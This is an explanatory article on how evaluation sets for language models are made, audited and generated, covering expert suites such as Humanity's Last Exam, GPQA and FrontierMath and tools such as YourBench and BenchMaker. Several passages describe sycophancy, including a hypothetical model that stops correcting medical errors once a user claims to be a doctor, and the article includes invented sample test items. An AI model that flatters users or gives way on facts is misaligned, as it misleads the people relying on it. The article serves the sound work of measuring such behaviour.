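# How evaluation sets for language models are made and checked

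## What an evaluation set is and how it can fail

An evaluation set is a collection of tasks and a way of grading the answers. Researchers use it to measure what a language model can do or how it tends to behave. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, take in text and produce text. Many can now also run code, search the web and work through long jobs alone.

A benchmark is an evaluation set that many groups share. The word comes from land surveying, where it meant a groove in a surface that gave surveyors a fixed point for measuring elevations (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025, *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*). A suite is several sets that their makers publish and run together.

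### The parts of a set

A single task in a set is an item. Here is an invented one:

> A sealed, rigid flask holds an ideal gas at 300 kelvin. What happens to the pressure when the temperature rises to 600 kelvin? (A) It halves. (B) It stays the same. (C) It doubles. (D) It quadruples.

The answer key, the reference answer used to mark a response, is C, because at constant volume the pressure of an ideal gas rises in proportion to its absolute temperature. The grader is whatever turns a response into a score. For this item, it can be one line of code that compares the model's letter with C and records a 1 or a 0. A model that picks letters at random will get about 25% of four-option items right, so that is the floor for a set of them.

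Multiple choice is popular largely because it is easy to grade. If the model answered in its own words, "twice as high" and "up by 100%" could both be correct, but a simple text comparison would not recognise both. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, call this the Key Problem: the best automatic tools for deciding whether two differently worded sentences mean the same thing are language models, which are also what is being tested. Evaluators can restrict answers to a form that a program can check, pay people to mark them, or accept the circularity and use a language model, called a judge model, to mark them.

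The second invented item is a coding job:

> A hotel's booking program has a function that counts the nights between arrival and departure. It gives wrong numbers for stays that run from one month into the next. Correct it.

The model receives the program's files. It does not receive the tests that the grader will run on the corrected version:

| Arrival | Departure | Nights the function must return |
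|---|---|---|
| 10 March | 12 March | 2 |
| 30 January | 2 February | 3 |
| 29 April | 2 May | 3 |

Many different programs would be correct, so the item uses tests instead of an answer key. The March stay is included because the old function already handled it and the repair must not break it. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes the same rule in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding set, where a solution has to make the failing tests pass without breaking the others. It also recommends writing a reference solution for every item, since a solution that passes all the graders proves that the item is solvable.

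A harness is the software that presents each item to the model, gives the model its tools and collects the answers. Inspect, a free package from the UK government's AI Security Institute, builds an evaluation from a dataset of samples (its word for items), a solver that produces an answer to each, and a scorer. The harness's settings can change the score. The hotel program is harder for a model that has two minutes and no way to run code than for one that has an hour and a command line, even though the item has the same wording.

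Evaluators then combine the marks into one number, usually the share of items the model got right. Models give different answers on different runs, so evaluators often have the model attempt each item several times, and the score depends heavily on how they combine the attempts. Suppose a model repairs the hotel program in 75% of attempts. The chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. The chance that all three succeed is 0.75³, or about 42%. Anthropic recommends the first measure for tools where one success is enough and the second for products whose users expect the same result every time.

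### What the sets are for

The most visible use of evaluation sets is to compare models. A company that announces a model usually publishes its scores beside those of rival models, and Eriksson and colleagues describe benchmarks as central to the release and marketing of AI tools. Developers also run evaluation sets internally on each new version before release, including items that earlier versions already handled well. They expect a score near 100% on those items, so a drop suggests that a change has broken something.

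Governments use evaluation sets to track risk. Under the European Union's AI Act, benchmarks help determine which general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", a category that carries extra duties. When a set covers dangerous knowledge, a high score is a reason for concern. In October 2026 the company Scale published DualChem, a benchmark that should help government agencies judge the risk of AI models in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

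Some evaluation sets measure a propensity, which is how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. A common example is flattery, which researchers call sycophancy. In a test conversation, a user might show the model a weak business plan and mention having resigned that morning to pursue it. There is no answer key for the model's reply, so the makers of the set write a rubric that might, for example, describe what separates kindness from false praise on a scale of one to ten. A person or a judge model applies the rubric to each conversation, and the final score is an average or the share of conversations above some threshold. That score depends on what the rubric's writers count as flattery, and another team could reasonably draw the line elsewhere.

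### Five ways to get a misleading score

Items can be faulty. If the gas question omitted the word "rigid", the flask might have a movable piston, in which case the pressure could stay the same and B would be right. Graders can also be faulty, either by failing good answers or by passing bad ones. If a fourth hidden test required a particular error message for a departure before the arrival, and the instructions didn't mention that message, good repairs would fail. If the April test were missing, a function that assumes every month has 31 days would pass, because it returns the correct 3 nights for the January stay, even though it incorrectly returns 4 for the April one. An audit is a systematic search for such faults in an existing set.

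A score can also reflect something other than the ability in the set's name. A set titled "scientific reasoning" whose items all resemble the gas question mostly measures memory of school physics. Even an accurate label may be too broad to help. Aspen Digital (2025) points out that one chemistry benchmark can cover the predictions of chemical models while another is a questionnaire about lab safety. The ability or tendency that a set should measure is its construct, and construct validity is the degree to which the set measures it. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter, adopts a strict definition from the psychometrician Denny Borsboom, under which a test is valid for a construct if the construct exists and differences in it cause the differences in scores. Scores alone cannot show that a set meets this definition, because different causes can produce identical scores.

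An evaluation set can also fail because its items are too easy or too hard. Item difficulty is how rarely a given group of models or people gets an item right. If every current model answers the gas question correctly, or every one misses it, the question cannot help anyone choose between them. A set reaches saturation when the best models score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. A related quantity, discrimination, measures how well success on one item goes with success on the rest of the set. An item that weak models pass and strong models fail has negative discrimination, which is a good reason to recheck its answer key. Difficulty can mislead because a broken item and a very hard one both produce a row of zeros. Anthropic advises that when a leading model fails an item in every one of many attempts, the item is more likely to be broken than very hard.

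Contamination is a model's exposure, before or during the test, to the items, their answers or close variants. The hotel's programmers might have posted their repair online, and the model might have trained on that page, or might find it during the test if the harness allows web searches. This is a failure of validity, because the score reflects memory rather than skill. It deserves separate treatment because a set that is sound when published can be contaminated a year later. Repeating the test doesn't reveal the problem. Stanford AIMS Lab gives the example of a coding benchmark with items from a popular tutorial site, whose rankings barely change from run to run even though the top places go to models that trained on the site.

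Finally, a set may have too few items. One model gets 14 of 20 right and another gets 16, and the ten-point gap between them rests on two questions. If the items are a random draw from a large pool of similar ones, the standard error of a score (its typical distance from the score on the whole pool) is

√(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the share of the pool that the model would get right and n is the number of items. For p = 70% and 20 items this comes to about 10 percentage points. For 500 items it is about 2.

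Adding items fixes only this last failure. If the answer key listed C far too often and a model tended to choose C, 2,000 such questions would give a precise but inflated score.

### Three views and five questions

People who build evaluation sets agree on most of these dangers but disagree about how to make sets that avoid them. Their views fall into three broad groups.

Some people favour shared suites that experts write and review. Everyone runs the same items under the same conditions, so results from different laboratories can be compared, and anyone can inspect the questions. *HELM Long Context* (Mai and Attia, 2025), which tests how models handle very long documents, aims for "transparent, comparable and reproducible" evaluation.

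Others want to create tests on demand. A researcher describes a behaviour, and language models write the items and often grade the responses. Anthropic released a tool of this kind, Bloom, arguing that evaluations take a long time to develop and then become obsolete, either because they leak into the training data of new models or because models become too capable for the tests to remain useful.

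Supporters of the third view put secrecy or renewal first. They either replace the items regularly or keep a held-out set (items they do not publish), so that developers cannot train models on them. In July 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a programme of this kind. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, the reasoning is that a model that has not seen the test data in advance should get a more objective grade than it would on a public benchmark.

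These views can mix. Experts can review generated items, and a generated set can stay secret. But time and money are limited, and each approach has a characteristic weakness that its supporters are prepared to tolerate. Shared suites are slow to write and sit in public view. Generated sets may contain hundreds of items that no person has read. With a secret set, outsiders have to trust that its owner checked the questions. How much each weakness matters turns on five questions:

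1. **Correctness.** Are the questions, answer keys and graders right?
2. **Validity.** Does the set measure the ability or tendency in its name?
3. **Difficulty.** Do the items separate the models in use today, and are they hard because of the ability in question or because of obscure wording and broken tests?
4. **Contamination.** Has the model already met the items or their answers?
5. **Comparability.** Can anyone put the result beside a result from another set, another laboratory or another month?

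The number of items is not on the list because nobody disputes the arithmetic. The number still affects the choice, because an item written by a specialist costs far more than one written by a model.

### A test by Friday

Suppose a company plans to release a model next week. On Monday, someone notices that the model stops correcting medical errors once the user claims to be a doctor. A colleague who researches the model has until Friday to find out how often this happens, and whether it happens more often than with the previous model.

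Suppose a well-regarded, expert-written set for sycophancy already exists. The researcher could run it that afternoon and compare the result with published scores for a dozen other models. But the imaginary users in the set ask for praise of their poems and business plans, and none of them claims to be a doctor. The score would reliably measure a related behaviour rather than the one the researcher is studying. A new set written by a panel of physicians would fit the problem much better but would take months to make.

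Working alone, the researcher might write twenty good conversations by Friday. If the old model gives way in 10% of them and the new one in 15%, that is two failures against three, too small a difference to tell the models apart. A language model could write three hundred conversations by Tuesday evening. The same rates would then give 30 failures against 45, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large only about one time in sixteen.

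However, nobody will have read most of those three hundred conversations. Suppose that in one out of ten the doctor's "error" is actually correct. A model should agree with the doctor in those thirty conversations, but the grader would count agreement as a failure. Thirty is also the total number of genuine failures expected from the old model. The comparison between the two models might still hold, because both would lose roughly the same marks, but the measured failure rates would be badly wrong.

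Keeping the items secret matters mainly for later models, since the model about to ship finished training before anyone wrote them. If the researcher publishes the conversations, a later model may train on them and learn to correct only these particular doctors. But nobody outside the company can check whether the doctors were wrong if the conversations stay private.

A product team deciding whether to delay the release by a week can probably use the generated set if someone with medical training spends an afternoon reading a sample of it. A regulator ranking the model against a competitor's would need items that both companies accept, which will not be ready by Friday.

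## The case for shared suites written and reviewed by experts

When a regulator ranks two companies' models, neither company will trust a test that the other wrote, but both will find it harder to object to one that hundreds of outside specialists wrote and anyone can read. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) presents its 2,500 academic questions as a common reference point for scientists and policymakers.

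Using the same items also makes a comparison more precise. Suppose two models would each get 70% of a large pool of items right. If one company draws 500 items from the pool and the other draws a different 500, the gap between the two scores has a standard error of √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3/500), or about 2.9 percentage points. If both models are tested on the same 500, items that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the gap. When only one of the models is right on one item in ten, the standard error is √(0.1/500), or about 1.4 points. In practice each company would write its own items instead of drawing from a shared pool, so a gap in the scores might only mean that one company had written easier questions.

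Good items also take knowledge that few people have. Humanity's Last Exam has questions on ancient Palmyrene inscriptions and the microanatomy of birds, according to Texas A&M University (2026), where one of the contributors teaches. A laboratory would struggle to employ someone for every such subject, but a shared project can use a little time from many specialists. Even within one discipline, a single expert can cover only part of the field. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) reports that Timothy Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal in mathematics, looked at some problems from the set of that name, which were not really in his area, and had no idea how to solve them.

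Publication then brings in reviewers whom nobody has to recruit. After releasing the exam, Phan and colleagues held a public review period and asked readers for corrections. Some outsiders went further and audited the exam themselves. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a revised version of the exam, cites one audit by the research organisation FutureHouse and another posted on Reddit. The original expert reviewers had missed the faults these people found, so this counts against expert review as well as in favour of publishing.

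### Contributed tasks and open review

BIG-bench, which appeared in 2022, took contributions from almost anyone through an open call at a workshop at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Teams at Google and OpenAI had committed to running the finished collection on their best models. According to ICLR's *Workshop on Enormous Language Models*, this would let researchers take part even if they could not afford to train giant models.

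Each "task" in BIG-bench is a small evaluation set, so BIG-bench as a whole is a suite. A contributor could submit a task either as a file of inputs paired with target answers or as a Python program that queried the model and could also measure the probability the model assigned to a given answer. Contributors worked in a public repository on GitHub, a site where programmers share and discuss code, and new tasks went through peer review on a rolling basis.

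The organisers of BIG-bench chose tasks by ten criteria. According to *Toward Next-Gen Language Models*, a task had to make sense to people, be unsolved by current models, and require more than memorising the internet. At release the suite had 204 tasks from 444 authors at 132 institutions, according to Synced's *444 Authors From 132 Institutions Release BIG-bench* (2022). In one task, the model has to find a single winning chess move, and in another, guess a film title from a row of emojis. Because running all 204 tasks was slow, the organisers also released a smaller subset, BIG-bench Lite.

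They also gave the tasks to people, who could search the internet. On multiple-choice questions about Hindu mythology, the best model scored about 76%, the average person about 61% and the best person 100%. Comparing models with people soon made it clear how quickly the suite was becoming outdated. According to systems-analysis.ru's *Big-Bench Hard*, the strongest model in the original study already beat the average human rater on about 65% of the tasks. Other researchers built a smaller set, BIG-Bench Hard, from the tasks that remained difficult.

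### Experts against people with a search engine

GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions from 2023, is much narrower. The "GP" stands for "Google-proof". David Rein and seven colleagues had specialists write four-option questions. Other specialists in the same field then tried to answer them, as did skilled people from outside the field who had unrestricted access to the web.

The specialists got 65% right and the outsiders 34%. If people guess at random among the four options when they do not know an answer, the specialists knew about 53% of the answers and the outsiders about 12%.

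If a second expert reaches the same answer as the author, the answer key is probably right. A question that a capable person with a search engine gets wrong probably requires training in the subject. The 35% that the experts missed is hard to interpret, because a miss can mean that the expert slipped or that the key is wrong. LabIndex, an online index of benchmarks, lists the expert score as 74% after discounting mistakes that were clear in retrospect.

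Most published GPQA scores come from a subset of 198 questions called GPQA Diamond. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* gives 65% as the expert score on this subset, but LabIndex gives 65% for GPQA as a whole and 81.3% for Diamond. If LabIndex is right, a model that scores 75% on Diamond is still behind the experts, although the commonly quoted 65% would put it ten points ahead.

### A filter of failing models

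The research non-profit Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI used language models for the first round of review for Humanity's Last Exam. Contributors submitted each question with its answer, a detailed solution, its academic subject, and their name and institution. Questions had to be original and have short, unambiguous answers that a quick search would not find. The organisers refused open-ended questions, questions of opinion and anything related to weapons of mass destruction.

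Each question then went to several leading models and was rejected if they answered it correctly. Multiple-choice questions passed only if the models did worse on average than random guessing. Phan and colleagues logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed.

People with graduate degrees in the relevant field reviewed the remaining questions. In the first round, they gave each question one to three reviews, scoring it against a rubric and suggesting improvements. In the second, the organisers and reviewers they had trained chose from the highly rated questions. They published 2,500 and kept a further set private. For one of the published questions, the model has to say how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports.

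The model filter saved experts a lot of time. At one to three reviews each, 13,000 questions take between 13,000 and 39,000 first-round reviews. Having people review every attempt would have taken several times as many. The filter also lets faulty questions through, because models fail those too.

Contributors competed for a prize pool of $500,000. The best 50 questions earned $5,000 each and the next 500 earned $500 each, so at least 1,950 of the 2,500 published questions earned no prize. The people who wrote them got co-authorship of the paper instead. *Nature* published the paper, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), in January 2026 with a consortium of the exam's contributors among its authors.

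### Commissioned problems with answers that a program can check

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, built FrontierMath with more than 60 mathematicians, including professors, Fields medallists and people who write problems for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Every problem had to be new and unpublished. A typical problem takes a specialist hours to solve, and the hardest take days.

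The answer must be something a computer can verify, such as a whole number, a matrix or a symbolic expression. This rules out problems whose answer is a written proof. A model might also guess the answer, so the authors aimed for answers that a solver would have less than a 1% chance of guessing without doing the mathematics. Large numbers and complicated objects are suitable, but "yes" or "2" would be too easy to guess. Reviewers looked specifically for shortcuts to the answer.

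According to the online encyclopedia systems-analysis.ru, authors had to submit a formal statement of the problem, the expected answer, a detailed solution and, where appropriate, a program that could check answers in under a minute on ordinary hardware. They also noted possible ambiguities and alternative methods, and estimated how much background knowledge, creative insight and working time the problem would require. Another expert then reviewed the submission without seeing the author's name, checking that it was correct and unambiguous and that the difficulty rating was fair.

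Epoch also had a random sample of problems reviewed a second time, and Besiroglu and colleagues report that about one in 20 needed correction. That estimate was far too low. The corrected version in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, released in June 2026, addresses errors in 42% of the problems.

During the test, a model can write and run Python code and use up to a million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. It submits its answer as a short program, which the grader runs for at most 30 seconds. Nobody has to judge the working, but a model that reaches the right number by faulty reasoning still gets full marks. This is why the authors worked so hard to make the answers difficult to guess.

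### Registries as a middle way

In all four projects a central team decided what went into the finished set. In a registry, by contrast, authors keep control of their own evaluation sets, and its maintainers set common rules for listing them. Inspect Evals, from the UK's AI Security Institute, is built around Inspect, the institute's testing package. Allaire, in *Announcing Inspect Evals*, describes it as a repository of community-contributed benchmarks, which the institute created with Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute.

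For Inspect Evals' first two years, contributors submitted code to one shared package. The maintainers wanted evaluations that the research community already used and that still separated the leading models. They also expected a published score for at least one leading model, so that reviewers could confirm the contributed code gave similar results. The project's *Technical Contribution Guide* gives lower priority to work from less prominent sources. It generally rules out evaluations that one person designed alone, without outside publication or adoption, unless there is strong evidence of their worth. Contributors may use AI to write code, but a person has to review and test all of it before submission.

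This system stopped working once the collection had grown to more than 120 evaluations. Thorough checks on every submission caused what the maintainers considered unreasonable friction, and keeping so many evaluations compatible within one package was difficult. On 8 May 2026, the maintainers stopped accepting code for new evaluations, as Inspect Evals' *About the Register* explains. Authors now keep the code in their own public repositories and submit a short file that points to an exact version of it.

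Automated checks then confirm that the repository is public, that the version exists and that no other evaluation has the same name. For new entries and significant changes, Anthropic's model Claude reads the code to check that the tasks exist and look runnable, that the description matches what the code does, and that nothing in it would steal passwords or mine cryptocurrency. A maintainer can overrule Claude. Entries no longer have to follow the guidance on validity and scoring, but Inspect Evals plans to show users how well each one follows it.

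Two laboratories that fix the exact version can still run identical items through identical software, which is much of what people want from a shared suite. But the maintainers no longer promise shared review. A user can infer from a new listing that the code roughly matches its description, but not that an expert has checked the answer key.

Such a collection is still useful to people with the resources to write their own tests. Manifund, a site where projects seek funding, lists the UK institute, its US counterpart CAISI and the evaluation organisation METR among the users of Inspect Evals. Before testing a new model, evaluators can run a familiar benchmark to check that their setup works. They can also use one to check whether a strange result from a different test is plausible.

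Other projects accept work from many authors but make the final selection centrally. *SkillsBench* (2026), a set that measures whether written guidance helps AI agents, received 400 candidate tasks from 142 contributors, and its maintainers selected from them. Contributors had to write the instructions themselves. The reasoning was that instructions written by a language model can carry the biases of the systems under test and often lack the detail that realistic tasks need. A program also had to be able to check every condition for success.

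### Cost, delay and who writes the questions

The prize money for Humanity's Last Exam comes to $200 per published question, not counting the reviewers' time. More demanding tasks need far more reviewing time. *ASI-Bench* (2026), a set of 60 scientific research projects, went through five rounds of review and more than 1,100 review assignments, or about 18 per task.

Organisers answer the objection about cost partly by offering contributors credit. Terminal-Bench's *Contributing* offers co-authorship to anyone who earns six points, with each accepted task worth two. Some institutions pay contributors. UK AISI ran a bounty for evaluation authors in 2024, and its technical staff reviewed each application. The expense is also easier to justify when dozens of laboratories use the result for years.

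*Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that the work needed substantial resources and that Epoch AI approached several funders before reaching an agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned 300 questions and owns them. It has the problems and their solutions, except for 50 solutions that Epoch withheld. Many of the mathematicians who contributed had not known about the arrangement, and Epoch conceded that it should have been more open with them. It promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they take part.

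Disclosure is fair to the contributors, but it does not solve the regulator's problem. A rival of OpenAI has good reason to object to a ranking based on questions that OpenAI owns, even if OpenAI never trains on them. Epoch AI's successor set, FrontierMath: Open Problems, comes closer to solving this problem. Epoch owns the set outright and sells access to the programs that check solutions, though OpenAI is the only buyer so far.

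The objection about delay is harder to answer. BIG-bench's organisers called it a "living benchmark" and planned to keep accepting tasks, which helps a suite keep up but doesn't help a researcher who needs a result within days. Phan and colleagues tried to make questions hard enough to last, though they wrote in early 2025 that models could plausibly score above 50% by the end of that year.

The makers of these sets answer the criticism that their authorship is narrow by citing the number and range of their contributors. Humanity's Last Exam had nearly 1,000 contributors from more than 500 institutions in 50 countries. They were geographically diverse, but most were professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees. They wrote in English, and the organisers put particular emphasis on mathematics. A nurse or an electrician would probably have chosen different questions. Smaller projects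 can be much narrower. In *ASI-Bench*, 12 of the 21 people who wrote the tasks list the same institution.

Review boards add their own tastes. In Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who helped choose the open problems, expects every mathematician to wonder why some of them are on the list, but hopes each will also find others that obviously belong. That may be the most agreement a shared suite can get, and it is more than a set by a single author can offer.

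### How much room the sets have left

By late 2026 the older sets can no longer distinguish between the best models. BIG-Bench Hard was the first to reach this point. Leading models already had near-perfect scores on many of its tasks, so *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) replaced each task with a harder one.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-6 Astra first on GPQA Diamond with 96.3% and Gemini 3.8 Flash third with 95.3%. The test has 198 questions, so that gap is about two questions, and each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models (*GPQA Diamond*). GPQA had nevertheless lasted about two and a half years when Epoch AI called it "clearly saturated" in May 2026 (*RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?*).

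Models have more room to improve on Humanity's Last Exam. The best score in the original paper was 13.4%, by OpenAI's o3-mini on the text-only questions. Codesota's *Humanity's Last Exam* lists 54.0% for Kimi K2.6 in April 2026, although other text on the same page still puts the top model below 35%. Stronger models have come out since April, so the current best score is probably higher. Scores are unlikely to reach 100% because some of the answer keys are wrong.

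In November 2024, none of six leading models could solve more than 2% of the problems in FrontierMath, and the best models now solve all but a small share. Epoch argues that evaluation sets can no longer rely on text-only questions that are easy to grade and that human experts can answer within hours, better than any model. New sets will have to drop at least one of those features, and Epoch expects them to take more time and money to build.

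FrontierMath: Open Problems consists of problems that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve, but whose solutions a program can check. In September 2026 Epoch added a "human + AI" label to its records because people directing AI systems had solved several of these problems, which they probably would not have solved without AI.

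## The case for tests that researchers generate on demand

Suppose a bank wants to know whether a language model can answer its Vietnamese customers' questions about mortgages. No shared test suite covers this. The bank's specialists could write a set themselves, but they have other work, and privacy rules can prevent them from using real customers' messages. In *STELLAR-E*, Sordo, Du and colleagues (2026) describe the problem from inside Deutsche Bank. Regulated firms have to keep checking their systems for bias, invented facts and rule breaches, but most existing sets are in English. The paper's program uses language models to write both the instructions and the reference answers, in whatever language and quantity the firm wants.

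No one will convene a panel of experts to write a test on one bank's mortgage rules, but a language model can write several hundred items overnight for a few dollars. When those items are no longer useful, it can write several hundred more from newer documents. For *YourBench*, Shashidhar, Fourier and colleagues (2025) collected more than 7,000 documents published after 1 March 2025, because a model that finished training before then cannot have read them.

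Tailored tests also have some official support. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft numbered AI 200-2, came out on 7 August 2026 and was open for comment until 6 October. It sets out a four-stage method for building an assessment around an organisation's own goals. The organisation chooses which concepts to measure, then puts the AI system through "events" that produce data on them. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) presents this as an alternative to one-size-fits-all tests. But the draft is about tailoring tests, not automating them, and an organisation could follow it while writing every item by hand.

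### From a source text to a question

A student with a textbook open can write a question that a better student with the book closed cannot answer. Majurski and Matuszek (2025) use the same advantage in *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*. A language model with a document in front of it should be able to write and correctly answer questions that it would find much harder without the document. It can therefore test models as capable as itself, at least on facts.

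Here is an invented source text, from a leaflet about storing medicine:

> Unopened vials keep for 24 months at 2 to 8 °C. Once opened, use within 28 days.

YourBench, a free tool from the company Hugging Face and the University of Illinois, first converts a document to plain text, replacing pictures with written descriptions. It then splits the text into chunks by comparing the meaning of neighboring sentences and starting a new chunk where the subject changes or the chunk gets too long. It also joins some chunks from different parts of the document, so that a question can require facts from more than one part. A model summarizes the whole document.

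The models that write the questions see the summary and one chunk at a time. They return a question, an answer and an exact quotation that supports the answer. From the leaflet, a model might produce:

> **Question:** How long can a nurse keep using a vial after first opening it?
> **Answer:** 28 days.
> **Quotation:** "Once opened, use within 28 days."

Several models from different companies work on the same chunk, because each tends to ask its own kind of question.

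A program then looks for each quotation in the source. It finds the stretch of text that fits best and computes

2M/(a + b),

where M is the number of characters that match in order, and a and b are the lengths of the quotation and of the stretch. An exact quotation scores 1. YourBench keeps a question only if its quotations score above 0.85 on average. This removes quotations that a model has made up, but it is a weak check on the answer. A model that misquoted the leaflet as "24 days" would still score about 0.97. The program also doesn't check whether the quotation supports the answer, so "24 months" could get through with a perfect quotation about 28 days.

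In the last step, the program groups questions that mean almost the same thing and keeps one from each group. A question from a large group counts for more in the final score, on the theory that many models generated questions about that fact because it matters.

Majurski and Matuszek use a simpler process. They treat each section of the document as a chunk, have a model list the topics in it that would make hard questions for a specialist, and then have the same model write one question per topic. The model must also justify its answer, which is meant to guard against wrong answers, but the justification is left out of the test. The process produced 210 questions from a review article on robotic prosthetic hands.

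### From a description or a map of skills

When there is no suitable document, researchers can use BenchMaker, which Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2026) present in *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory*. It needs only a short description of the ability to be tested and the form of the questions. The team first simply asked a model for questions, but the results were repetitive, the answers were often wrong, and the model's judgments of difficulty were nearly useless.

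To get more variety, BenchMaker has the model list features that can vary between questions, and gives each new question a random combination of them. The model writes five candidates at a time, and the program keeps the one whose vocabulary differs most from that of earlier questions. To catch wrong answers, the model checks each step as it writes and starts again if it finds a mistake. Afterwards it takes its own test several times. If its most common answer to a question disagrees with the answer key, it compares the reasoning behind the two answers and picks the better one. BenchMaker also uses the share of attempts that disagree with the key to estimate difficulty. It adds the hardest questions so far to the prompt as examples and asks the model to write harder ones.

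Yuan and colleagues added these steps one at a time to a set of mathematics questions. A judge model scored the correctness of the answer keys on a scale where MATH, a well-known human-written set, counts as 1. The two checks on correctness raised the score from 0.66 to 0.99. They also lowered the models' error rate on the hardest questions from 55% to 43%, probably because wrong keys had caused some right answers to be marked as errors. The steps that make questions harder then raised the error rate to 65%, but the correctness score fell to 0.92.

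*Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes FLAME, from the Vector Institute in Canada. A specialist first chooses textbooks and turns their parts and chapters into a list of areas, each divided into competencies. This takes a few hours, since the textbooks' authors have already done most of the sorting. Every test item belongs to one competency, so researchers can use the results to see where a model is weak.

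FLAME also writes the solution before the question. One model builds a chain of steps, each applying a concept from the chapter to the result of an earlier step. In corporate finance, the chain might work out a firm's cost of capital, use it to value two projects and then compare them. The model then writes a question that supplies the starting numbers and asks which project to choose. A second model checks each step, which is easier than solving the problem from scratch. Islam and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro as the writer and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as the checker. The writer repairs faulty items, and the program drops those that keep failing.

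The map shows gaps in the shared sets. Islam and colleagues sorted the machine-learning questions from two of them into their own list of areas. There were 21 questions from Humanity's Last Exam and 85 from MMLU-Pro, a popular multiple-choice set covering many subjects, and several areas had few or none. The generated set has 970 questions, spread almost evenly across the areas. On those questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 scored about the same on recommender systems but very differently on online learning, in which a program learns from data as it arrives. A company that needs a model for online learning would not see that difference in an overall score.

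### How good the questions are

The makers of all four tools had people check a sample of items. For three of the tools, they also compared models' scores on a generated set with their scores on a human-written one. A correlation of 1 means the two scores rise together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. A rank correlation depends only on the order of the models.

| Tool | Items that people found sound | Agreement with a human-written set | Cost |
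|---|---|---|---|
| YourBench | about 85% of 2,000 | rank correlation 1.00 (seven MMLU subjects, 8 models) | under $15 for seven subjects |
| Majurski and Matuszek | 111 of 120 | rank correlation 0.83 (six MMLU-Pro subjects) | about $16 a run, half of it for testing the models |
| BenchMaker | 74 of 80 | correlation 0.97 (MMLU-Pro, 21 models) | half a cent per item |
| FLAME | 199 of 202 | not measured | 28 cents per item |

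The second column mixes different kinds of check. Shashidhar and colleagues had twenty trained annotators judge whether each question was clear, sensible and answerable from the source text, but not whether the answer key was right, so the 85% doesn't account for wrong keys. That figure is also an average over many question-writing models. OpenAI's o3-mini reached 96%, but its questions covered the narrowest range of topics. Qwen2.5 32B, an open model from Alibaba, covered the widest range and reached 81%.

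Majurski and Matuszek did check the answers. They also found that the source text fully supported only 104 of the 120 items. In some of the other 16, the model had added a correct fact of its own, which does little harm. In others, the question referred to the document itself, such as one about how "the text" describes the protective films on the Statue of Liberty and on stainless steel. A model taking the test can't answer that without seeing the text.

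Six of the 80 BenchMaker items were faulty: three had wrong answers and three had confusing questions. A judge model flagged five of the 80, but only three of those were among the six faulty items. If that pattern holds more widely, automatic checking catches about half of the faulty items and also discards some good ones.

The evidence for FLAME is the strongest. Islam and colleagues had specialists solve each sampled problem themselves before comparing their answer with the key. They found three errors in 100 machine-learning problems and none in 102 finance problems. The specialists also examined 88 problems that at least one of the two strongest models had got wrong, where wrong keys should be more common, and found only two wrong keys. However, one of those models had written the problems and the other had checked them. If both had made the same mistake while building a problem, both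 would probably have matched the wrong key, and the problem would not have been in that sample.

The samples are also small. One of the two finance sets contributed 22 of the randomly chosen problems, and finding no errors in 22 problems is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 13%. The specialists spent 118 hours checking 290 problems, or about 24 minutes each. At that pace, checking the full set of 1,854 would take around 740 hours. Generating the problems cost $515, so nearly all the cost of a fully checked set would be the specialists' time.

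### What the correlations show

YourBench's perfect rank correlation with MMLU, the older set that MMLU-Pro extends, is less impressive than it looks. Shashidhar and colleagues gave the tool a few Wikipedia pages on each of seven subjects and compared the results with the matching parts of MMLU. Averaged over the seven subjects, the models came out in the same order on both sets. But the second, third and fourth models scored 83.4%, 80.3% and 77.6% on MMLU, and 69.9%, 69.6% and 69.3% on the generated set. The gap between second and fourth fell from 5.8 points to 0.6, while each average has a standard error of almost one point, so those three models could easily change places with a fresh batch of questions.

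The match is also much worse when scores are broken down by subject, with a rank correlation of only 0.30 across the 56 pairs of model and subject. Much of this comes from shifts in difficulty. In virology, seven of the eight models scored higher on the generated questions than on the originals. In social science, the best model fell from 91% to 52%, and seven of the eight scored between 46% and 52%. The social science questions may be hard, or a large share of them may be ambiguous or broken, which would also hold strong and weak models down to similar scores.

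Majurski and Matuszek compared generated questions with human-written ones from twelve older datasets. The rank correlation between models' scores on the two sets was 0.91 for multiple choice but only 0.61 when models had to answer in their own words. The results also depended on which model wrote the questions. GPT-4.1 mini put so much detail into its questions that nearly every model scored close to 100%.

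Yuan and colleagues tested how many items BenchMaker needs. The correlation with MMLU-Pro was 0.90 with 125 items and 0.97 with 500. The correlations were slightly weaker for mathematics (0.93) and common sense (0.95). At half a cent each, 500 items cost $2.50.

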